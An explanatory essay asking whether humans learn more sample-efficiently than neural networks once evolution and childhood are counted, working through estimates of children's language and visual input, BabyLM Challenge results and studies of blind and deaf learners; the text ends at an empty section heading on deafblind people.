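# Are humans more sample-efficient learners than neural networks once evolution and childhood are counted?

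## What does it mean to learn from fewer examples?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. Machine learning researchers apply it mostly to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and game-playing systems, which learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. The measure also applies to people, and networks appear less efficient by comparison. People seem to pick up a new word or game from a handful of examples, while networks train on trillions of words or years of simulated play.

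In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Generalizing means doing well on cases that did not appear in training. By June 2026, Patel was making the case himself in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading language model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat less than one English word.

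Nobody starts a new game as a blank slate, because evolution and childhood have already shaped the brain. Perhaps together they did for the person what the long first stage of training does for a network. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument to Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that language models start as random numbers, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. He places a network's training somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He also acknowledges that the difference in data is real and says he does not fully know the explanation.

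Neither position is new. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) criticized neural networks for needing far more practice than people, and anticipated the objection that the comparison was unfair because people start with an advantage. They agreed that people have a rich head start, and argued that this was what the machines lacked. One can therefore accept the objection and still hold the criticism, so how far the two sides disagree depends on what one counts.

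### How a network learns

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight (or parameter). The nearest counterpart in a brain is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often many millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and a reward such as a game score takes the place of the correct answer.

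Language models learn in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues to change the weights, using a smaller and more specific dataset. In-context learning changes no weights; the model infers what to do from examples or instructions that the user puts in the prompt.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, separated pretraining from in-context learning. They pretrained a network of 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens of synthetic sequences, each generated by a new small random program. The training data contained no text in any real language. Then they froze the weights and fed the network Wikipedia text in one of six languages. A byte, which holds one English letter, has 256 possible values, so a predictor that guesses blindly needs eight bits to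 encode each one. After a million bytes, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. Predicting bytes is far short of speaking Korean, but whatever the network learned about Korean in particular came from the prompt. Pretraining had given it a way to learn such things. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a slow outer process shapes a learner so that its fast inner process needs little data.

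### Task, threshold, unit and starting point

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, writes the definition as a formula:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

Dorner compares how many samples algorithms need to reach the same score, because needing twice as many means half the efficiency, while twice the score in a game may not mean twice the skill. On a standard set of Atari video games, Dorner estimated that sample efficiency doubled every 10 or 18 months, depending on which older algorithm's score was the target.

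The Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes, shows why sample efficiency is hard to compare. Lake and colleagues compare DQN, an early reinforcement-learning network that played for 924 hours, with a professional gamer who practised for about two, a ratio of almost 500 to one. But this is only a ratio of practice time. A ratio of sample efficiency would compare the practice each needed to reach the same score, and DQN finished with less than 10% of the gamer's. An improved version reached 19% of the gamer's score after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours, and eventually 83%. Calculating the ratio at the 19% mark would also require knowing how many minutes the gamer took to pass it, which can't be worked out from the two-hour total.

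The size of the gap between people and DQN also depends on whether the task is to score points at Frostbite or to play it for any goal you like. Someone who can play for points can switch at once to playing for the lowest possible score, or to staying alive as long as possible, but DQN would have to retrain. Much of the research that compares networks with people relies on loosely matched tasks or on results from separate studies, according to *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which gives children and networks the same problems under controlled conditions.

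The comparison also depends on what counts as one sample. DQN replayed each frame of play from a stored record about eight times on average. Replayed frames usually aren't counted again, and the 924 hours exclude them. Text raises a similar problem. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character, so a million bytes is a different amount of reading in each language. Meister (2022), in *Learning fast and slow*, used a common unit from information theory to compare quite different tasks and species, plotting how much information an animal extracts against the number of experiences it needed.

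The choice of when to start counting examples can distort a comparison between learners more than anything else. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow in which a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one with food under it. The monkey got six tries with that pair, sometimes with left and right swapped, and then a new pair appeared. After many pairs, the monkeys had learned that the food always stayed with the same object in each pair, and from then on they needed only one try with a new pair. A monkey therefore needed one example to learn which object hid the food if we count from the new pair, but a great many if we count from the beginning of the experiment.

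### How prior knowledge saves data

The monkeys had gained a prior, also called an inductive bias, which is a set of assumptions or preferences that a learner holds before it sees the data for a task. A small calculation shows how much a prior can help.

Suppose an island has 20 kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, and a forager wants a rule that sorts them. If any combination is possible, there are 2^20 candidate rules, a little over a million. The forager picks mushrooms at random, an expert tells her whether each is edible, and she adopts any one rule that agrees with all the answers. She wants to be 95% sure that her rule will be wrong about at most 10% of the mushrooms she will meet.

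Call the tolerated error ε (here 0.1), the tolerated chance of failure δ (0.05), and the number of candidate rules |H|. A bad rule, one that errs more often than ε, agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is in turn no more than e^(−εm). Since there are at most |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives

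m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 2^20 rules, this comes to about 169 examples. A second forager knows that the 20 kinds fall into three families and that the members of a family are all alike, so she has only 2^3 = 8 candidate rules and needs about 51 examples. She uses the same procedure as the first forager, keeping a rule that fits, but someone who watched only the training would conclude that she was the better learner by a factor of three.

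Each piece of knowledge that halves the number of candidates saves about seven examples, and the families halve it 17 times. Cutting the tolerated error to 5% doubles both example counts. The guarantee comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020) defines a problem's sample complexity in this theory as the minimum number of inputs needed to secure such a result. The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, though a lucky forager may manage with fewer. It does not predict how many a real network needs, because networks do not work through a list of rules.

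A prior can also be wrong. If one family contains both edible and deadly kinds, none of the eight rules is correct, and the second forager will never find the correct rule, however many examples it sees, though the first eventually would. Botvinick and colleagues likewise argue that a strong bias speeds up learning only if the truth lies within the narrow range the learner considers. They count the weak biases of ordinary neural networks among the main reasons early reinforcement learning was so slow. Such networks can fit almost anything, so they need a lot of data to narrow down the possibilities.

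In machine learning, prior knowledge like the second forager's usually comes from what the designers know about the problem. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* describes how a meta-learning system can instead infer a good bias from data on related tasks. In that case, the knowledge that saved her 118 examples was itself learned from earlier examples, possibly more than 118 of them. The dispute about people and networks is over whether to count those earlier examples.

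### Three ways of counting

There are three places to start the clock.

| Count | For a person | For a network |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-only | Practice and examples since first meeting the skill | Examples in the prompt or in fine-tuning; all of training, if the network began with random weights |
| Lifetime | Everything experienced since birth | All training data, pretraining included, plus the prompt |
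| Evolution-included | The lifetime count, plus whatever evolution contributed before birth | The lifetime count, plus, on a strict reading, whatever the designers built in |

DQN began each game with random weights, so its skill-only count and its lifetime count are both 924 hours. The gamer's skill-only count is two hours, but their lifetime count is a couple of decades, which is why the Frostbite comparison is so easy to call unfair. A pretrained language model has a similar gap, since its skill-only count can be as low as one example in a prompt while its lifetime count is in the trillions of tokens. It is easy to compare one learner's skill-only count with another's lifetime count without noticing, for instance by setting a teenager's 20 hours at the wheel against everything a self-driving system ever trained on.

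The network that processed Wikipedia text with frozen weights has an entry in every row. The skill-only count includes a million bytes of English, somewhat under 200,000 words. The lifetime count adds 150 billion synthetic tokens. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their sequence generator by how well the results transferred to natural language, so a little knowledge of real language entered through the design, even though the training data contained none. This is the network's closest equivalent to an inheritance, and only the longest count includes it.

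Evolution's contribution is the hardest to measure. Botvinick and colleagues treat evolution as the slowest in a series of learning processes, in which it shapes the brain's architecture and learning rules, these speed up learning within a lifetime, and that learning speeds up learning the next task. If they are right, the experience of a person's ancestors is in some sense data that the person has benefited from. But one could count every life that was subject to natural selection, or only the information that ended up in the genome, and the two counts differ by many orders of magnitude.

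The right count depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how many demonstrations a new task will take needs the skill-only count. A low skill-only count doesn't show that the brain runs a better learning procedure than a network does, because a head start would also produce a low count. Lake and colleagues do not take a position on how much of the human head start is inborn and how much comes from experience. The split hardly matters for their purpose, which is building machines that learn as people do, because a machine without the head start lacks something either way.

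### Data, computation and energy

None of these counts measures how much computation the learning took. Dorner compares DQN, which trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game in 9.5 days, with MuZero, a later system that trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. MuZero used a hundred times the data in a nineteenth of the time because it ran on tens of modern specialised chips. In one simulator, a billion frames cost about 25 dollars. At that price developers have little reason to economise, so how much data a system uses may reflect its builders' budget as much as any limit on what it could learn from less. Developers have more reason to economise when training robots, because real-world practice is slow and machines break.

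Computation can also substitute for data. When DQN replays a stored frame, it does more calculations without gathering new experience, and a learner can get much more out of a small set of examples this way. Energy use is a separate measure because it depends on the hardware as well as the number of calculations, so a learner could need few examples but use a lot of electricity.

A system with poor sample efficiency can still be a good investment. Patel, who thinks networks learn far less efficiently than people, points out that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, which nobody can do with a human trainee.

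## How much language does a child need, and how much does a model need?

Patel gets 200 million words by assuming that a child hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes 11.7 million words a year and 210 million by age 18, so the multiplication is right. But the assumed rate is higher than researchers have measured in homes.

### What a child hears

Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, had young American children wear recorders all day and used software to estimate how many words adults spoke around them. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, take from that study a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The count includes overheard speech but not reading, which can later add about 5.5 million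 words a year for a child who reads an hour a day at 250 words a minute. Patel's total is therefore plausible for a teenager who reads a great deal, but too high for most small children.

Speech addressed to the child varies even more than the total. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that it differs by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. The Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, are near the bottom. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (2019), Cristia and colleagues found that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking to any child under four. At 150 words a minute, that is under 1,800 words in a 12-hour day and well under a million a year. Tsimane children still grow up speaking Tsimane. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020), Casillas, Brown and Levinson recorded ten small children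 in southern Mexico, in a village where adults also seldom address them directly. The children's rough milestones (babbling, first words, first word combinations) suggested that they were getting the language input they needed.

It isn't clear how much of the overheard speech to count. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites several studies in which overheard speech did little for children learning English, while speech addressed to them helped a good deal. If only addressed speech counts, a Tsimane four-year-old has learned to talk from fewer than three million words. But those studies mostly measured vocabulary, and a child who knows fewer words may still know the grammar.

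### The ratio

Meta reported training Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout (2025) on about 40 trillion. Developers of the strongest closed models mostly don't publish their figures, and Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions. The table below shows three corpus sizes divided by three estimates of the number of words a person has encountered by age 18, counting each token as three quarters of a word.

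| Words met by age 18 | 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million (2 million a year) | 310,000 | 830,000 | 4.2 million |
| 126 million (7 million a year) | 90,000 | 240,000 | 1.2 million |
| 210 million (Patel's rate) | 54,000 | 140,000 | 710,000 |

The first two rows extend the early-childhood rates to 18 and ignore reading, so they make the person's total too small and the ratio too large. Patel's "close to a million fold" would require a corpus of around 200 trillion tokens. His own count of words gives a ratio between 50,000 and 150,000 for the corpora that Meta has described. Older comparisons give lower ratios because the corpora were smaller. Frank (2023) put the difference at four or five orders of magnitude in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. According to BabyLM, a research competition, the 2022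 model Chinchilla was trained on over 10,000 words for every one that a 13-year-old has heard.

Errors in the childhood figures hardly matter at this scale. Even if the true total were ten times Patel's figure, the smallest ratio in the table would still be above 5,000.

Like the hours of practice at Frostbite, though, these ratios compare learners that reached different levels. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry. No 18-year-old can do all that, and nobody knows how many words it would take to teach one. The table also doesn't show how much text a model would need to learn only what an 18-year-old knows.

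### Deaf learners

Patel thinks people could manage on far fewer than 200 million words. He argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than that and are still fully intelligent. He gives no count of the signs they see, and deaf children differ enormously in how much language they are exposed to.

Fewer than one in ten deaf children have deaf parents. When those parents sign, the child receives a complete language from birth and learns it on much the same schedule as a hearing child learns speech. Bellugi and Fischer (1972), in *A comparison of sign language and spoken language*, asked people fluent in both to tell the same story each way. The storytellers produced fewer signs than words per second, because signs take longer to make, but they conveyed propositions at about the same rate, since one sign can express what takes several words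 in English. Counting signs would therefore understate how much language the child receives. A signing child has to be looking to follow other people's conversations, so the total may well be somewhat lower, but not far lower.

Most deaf children are born to hearing parents who don't sign, and many of these children get little usable language for years, which harms them. In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared people who had taken up a new language later in life. Those who had a language in infancy did well, whether they were deaf or hearing and whether that first language was signed or spoken. Deaf people who had little language in infancy did poorly, whether the later language was signed or spoken. The harm can extend beyond grammar. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua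 who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults were worse at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do.

So the argument from deaf people fails as Patel states it. Native signers probably receive about as much language as hearing children, and the children who receive much less are harmed. The Tsimane are better evidence that a person can learn language from little input. The studies of deaf people also show that the age at which a person encounters a sentence clearly matters, whereas a lifetime total counts a sentence encountered at age one the same as one encountered at ten.

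### Training a model on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, limits the amount of training data and compares what language models learn from it. In the "strict" track, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, a limit Warstadt and colleagues chose by rounding up their estimate of a child's language input by age 12. The "strict-small" track allows at most 10 million words, roughly a child's input in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a corpus of transcribed conversation, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

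The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In the first round the organisers dropped test items with words that were absent or very rare in the 10-million-word corpus, so that a small vocabulary would not count against a model. Other tests cover reading comprehension (GLUE, for which the entrants fine-tune their models) and everyday world knowledge (EWoK). Since 2025 the organisers have also checked whether a model gives low probability to the words that slow human readers down.

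ELC-BERT won both tracks in the first round. It differs from the standard network in that each layer takes in a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. It scored 85% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 80% after 10 million. Meta's Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, scored 84%. Individual people score a little under 90%, and their majority answers score 96%.

ELC-BERT appears to match Llama 2 with about one part in 15,000 of the text, which would nearly close the gap between networks and people for grammar. But some of this result comes from the kind of model. ELC-BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama 2 learned to predict the next word from the text before it. Bazin and colleagues find that fill-in models do better on grammar tests in general. The best pure next-word model in their survey scored 75% after training on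 100 million words, nine points below Llama 2.

ELC-BERT also made more than 450 passes through the 100 million words and more than 2,000 through the 10 million, so it processed about as much text as BERT, a 2018 model with a corpus of over three billion words. A child hears most sentences once. Since 2025 the organisers have capped the number of words processed, including repeats, at one billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, which usually means ten passes. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) accept that people may mentally revisit what they have heard, but find dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible. They also wanted to stop teams with more computers from winning by repetition. Bazin and colleagues consider even ten passes a large concession to the networks.

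The cap seems to have lowered the models' scores. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trains on both fill-in and next-word prediction. It scored 86% on BLiMP with 100 million words and 81% with 10 million, under rules that let it repeat its data freely. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score posted in 2026 was 80.75%. The organisers rewrote their testing software in between, so the cap may not explain the whole drop.

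No one beat the older design in the larger track in 2025 either. The winner, a model trained to restore text with varying amounts hidden, averaged 58.4 over the language tests, while a copy of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the cap averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best such copy, using a method that hides the words the model predicts least accurately. The winners in all these rounds changed the network or its training task. So did the winning team in a separate Chinese contest with a limit of 102 million words, which trained its model to predict the pronunciation of the characters as well (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*).

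Making the data more like a child's has helped much less. In the first round, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum that went from easy to hard text. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity and other measures, and most saw no consistent gain. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, and again they didn't produce the best models. Bazin and colleagues note that orderings computed from the network's own progress have more effect than orderings designed by people, which suggests that what is easy for a child may not be easy for a network.

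Training on speech addressed to children does not seem to help models much either. Bazin and colleagues describe two small models trained on 4.3 million words each, one on transcripts of conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, that got the same BLiMP score. In other comparisons in their survey, child-directed speech did slightly better or slightly worse than other text. They conclude that children and these networks are probably doing different computations, since a good model of a child ought to benefit from the kind of input children get.

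Training on images as well as text has, if anything, made models worse at language. The one 2025 entry that combined the two averaged 49.0 on the language tests, against 55.8 for the organisers' image-and-text model. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), found that models trained with images do worse on purely verbal tests. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, say they dropped the separate image track because it drew few entries and none had beaten the baselines. These results are weak evidence about children, because the images were captioned photographs that a separate, frozen network had already turned into numbers. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this format may have limited the models' performance.

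For 2026 the organisers added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports that by September the leaderboard had 55 entries at 100 million words and 127 at 10 million.

### Grammar comes cheap, knowledge does not

Increasing the training data from 10 million to 100 million words raised GPT-BERT's BLiMP score by only five points. A network learns most of the common grammar it will get from 100 million words in the first 10 million.

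Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, having heard about 50 million words. Gilkerson's rates of 2 to 7 million words a year give a lower total, between 10 and 35 million. The best models score within a few points of an individual adult on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, or two to ten times the five-year-old's total. They reread those words during training and still fall short of the adult, so the true ratio at equal scores is larger by some unknown amount. It is far below the 50,000 or more in the table, entirely because this comparison covers only grammar.

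Children also learn constructions they rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "is the boy who sleeping can swim?", and children learn to avoid this although they seldom hear a sentence that would show the simpler rule to be wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky took such cases as a sign that children are born with constraints on the grammars they will consider, which would be a strong prior like the forager's mushroom families. A next-word model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute Chomsky's argument, contrary to what some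 psychologists and philosophers have said. The results don't establish it either, since a better network might succeed without any built-in grammar.

Another of the challenge's tests measures priors directly. The testers fine-tune a model on examples that fit two rules equally well, a superficial one ("the sentence contains the word *the*") and a grammatical one ("the sentence contains an adjective"), then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. Most first-round entries leaned towards the superficial rule, but ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, while Llama 2 scored 0.26 after two trillion tokens. So a network's design can provide some of the preference for grammatical rules that it would otherwise need more text to learn.

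Models of this size have barely improved at world knowledge. EWoK tests it by comparing two pieces of text, only one of which fits ordinary facts about objects, space and people, so guessing scores 50%. Every entry that Charpentier and colleagues plotted in 2025 scored below 60%. These models also fall well short of children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or beside the point, and they can't reliably pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Even with fine-tuning, they trail both Llama and people on GLUE.

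Some of this shortfall is expected, because a model can't learn facts that are missing from its 100 million words of training text. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger corpus. The researchers filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens that kept to the American primary-school curriculum, trained models of up to five billion weights on it, and trained matching models on the same amount of unfiltered text. Larger model size, further training and examples in the prompt each improved performance on primary-school material, but none helped much on material from higher grades. What the models could do depended mainly on what the text had covered.

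A model that knows what a ten-year-old knows may have been trained on far more words than the child has heard. Li and colleagues' corpus of 88 billion tokens is around 66 billion words, which is between 900 and 3,300 times the 20 to 70 million words a ten-year-old has heard. They were not looking for the smallest corpus that would work, and a smaller one might. The child's word count also leaves out what the child learned by watching, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a ball rolls downhill.

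## How much information reaches a child through the senses?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, put a number on what a child takes in by watching. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he started from the two optic nerves, which run from the eyes to the brain and have about two million fibres between them. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day:

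2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds an hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has processed 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. The child has received more than 50 times as much data, and would exceed the model's total within 300 hours awake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concludes that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it rather than from language. If so, a lifetime count has to include sight, and on these figures the child has used far more data than the model.

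### Correcting the estimate

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second is too high for a fibre under ordinary conditions. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, played films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of the ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. They repeated each clip 60 to 100 times. Differences between repeats are noise, and subtracting that noise from the total variation in the spikes leaves the information about the film. A cell carried between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on its type. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so LeCun's figure was about eight times too high.

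His figure is closer to the most a fibre could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that very strong stimuli can make ganglion cells fire 50 spikes a second, each carrying about two bits, or 12.5 bytes a second per cell. Koch's cells fired only 3 to 10 spikes a second in response to the natural scenes.

LeCun has since lowered the estimate himself. LeCun (2025) and *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, both use one byte a second. He also raised his figure for the model's text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The four-year-old's total is now 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the model's 0.9 × 10^14, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he described the two amounts as about the same.

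A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong makes further corrections and extends the calculation to age 12. Both eyes see largely the same scene, so the post counts them as 1.2 eyes instead of two. It raises the corpus to 40 trillion tokens, Meta's figure for Llama 4 Scout. It also measures text by information instead of file size. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. A token has about four letters, so it carries about four bits, although it takes up 16 on a disk. The table applies the corrections one at a time for a twelve-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds.

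| Assumption changed | Child, in bits | Text, in bits | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeCun's 2024 figures) | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 200 |
| 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 10 bytes | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 25 |
| 1.2 eyes' worth instead of two | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10^15 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 4 |
| 4 bits a token instead of 16 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 15 |

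The final figure of 15 probably credits the child with too much information. The last step removes the predictable part of the text, but no step does the same for the visual signal after it leaves the eye. Koch and colleagues treated every ganglion cell as an independent channel, while acknowledging that neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* describes reconstructing the path of a moving bar from many retinal cells at once. After the first few cells, adding more hardly improved the reconstruction because they were highly redundant. A real scene contains more than one moving bar, so the redundancy there may be smaller.

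### From the eye to behaviour

Zheng and Meister reach a very different total by measuring what people do. A fast typist copies two words a second, which is 10 bits a second at five letters a word and one bit a letter. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, and a record holder memorised an arrangement within 5.5 seconds, at about 12 bits a second. The rate is about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister take 10 bits a second as the typical rate.

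At 10 bits a second, a twelve-year-old has taken in 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes, and the model's text is 80,000 times larger. A person who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would collect less than four gigabytes.

So the same child is 15 times ahead of the model or 80,000 times behind it, depending on where one measures the signal between the retina and the hand. The nervous system discards most of that signal along the way. *The restless brain* gives rates for two points in between, and its figure for the optic nerve is well below the one based on Koch's recordings.

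| Where one measures | Bits a second | Total by age 12 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10^17 | Child ahead 2,000 times |
| Optic nerves (from Koch and colleagues) | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | Child ahead 15 times |
| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 2 × 10^14 | Roughly equal |
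| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | Text ahead 80 times |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | Text ahead 80,000 times |

For learning, the more relevant quantity is probably how much information is new, meaning that the child could not have predicted it from what it already knew. The rates given here measure only how much information arrives at the eye or how much a person uses in behaviour. A child who spends an hour in a kitchen receives some 40 billion bits through the optic nerves, but most of them repeat what it learned in the first few minutes. The amount of new information shrinks as the child learns, because the child gets better at predicting.

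A signal can carry more bits without offering more to learn. Koch and colleagues note that ganglion cells carry more information in response to random flicker than to natural scenes, yet a child would learn almost nothing about the world from a screen of static. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but still considers it rich in information about how the world works.

Patel counts sensory input in tokens, as a model that handles images would, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, and 400 times fewer than Llama 4 Scout was trained on. According to the LessWrong post, the same input plausibly matches or exceeds the largest training corpora in tokens. The estimates can differ this much because video has no natural token size, and an encoder's designers can choose how finely to divide a scene.

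### Does the slow count miss what people learn without noticing?

The figure of ten bits a second describes how fast people carry out a task with a known right answer. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, likewise treats it as the flow of information that changes a task's outcome. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip.

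Millions of images might also shape the brain gradually, without deliberate perception. Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes to estimate how much information this could add. Ordinary surroundings have edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they gained only log2(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister argue that the typical colours and textures of natural scenes would also take only a few bits to describe.

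The calculation covers only the simplest statistics of images, though. Recognising a grandmother's face or knowing how a blanket folds takes much more information than a range of angles, and the evidence from kittens sets no limit on how much of that a child learns by looking. Zheng and Meister grant that such learning is possible in principle, but know of no convincing account of how it would work. Ten bits a second is therefore a reasonable figure for deliberate action, but it is doubtful that it applies to learning to see.

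Comparing the child's 2 × 10^9 bits with the whole corpus is also lopsided, since the text figure counts everything that arrives. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion weights, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 1.7 × 10^12 bits, about 1% of the information in its training data. If we count only what the model could have kept, its lead over the child falls from 80,000 times to under 900.

### People who grow up without sight

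Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the LessWrong post, doubts that the amount of sensory data explains human intelligence. He estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. If that is right, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10^13 bits, and the model's text contains seven times that amount. Yet people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that require sight. Patel makes the same argument.

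How much sensory input a blind child loses is uncertain. One guess, from the LessWrong post, is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the visual total, so a blind child would lose only about half the input. Both figures are rough guesses, and the argument is much weaker if the loss is closer to half.

Studies of blind children find delays, mostly in movement and in reasoning about space and other people. In *Insights from the Blind* (1977), Selma Fraiberg followed blind babies who had no other disability and found that they reached for objects, crawled and walked months later than sighted babies. Some spatial difficulties last into adulthood. In *Impairment of Auditory Spatial Localization in Congenitally Blind Human Subjects* (2014), Gori, Sandini and colleagues played adults three sounds from different positions and asked whether the second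 came from closer to the first or the third. Adults blind from birth did much worse than sighted adults, which suggests that vision normally helps the brain map where sounds come from.

Blind children also take longer to understand that someone else can hold a mistaken belief. Earlier studies had put the delay at four years or more, but they often used tests that relied on visual experience. *Validity of False Belief Tasks in Blind Children* (Brambring and Asbrock, 2010) used tests that relied on touch and sound instead. On these tests, blind children reached the passing standard at six years and eight months, 19 months later than sighted children.

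Blindness impairs language less, even language about sight. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Landau and Gleitman described a blind girl who raised her hands when an adult told her to "look up", whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She used "look" to mean exploring with her hands and kept it distinct from "touch". In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny found that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about animals' shape, size and texture, and differed most about colour.

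### Deafblind people

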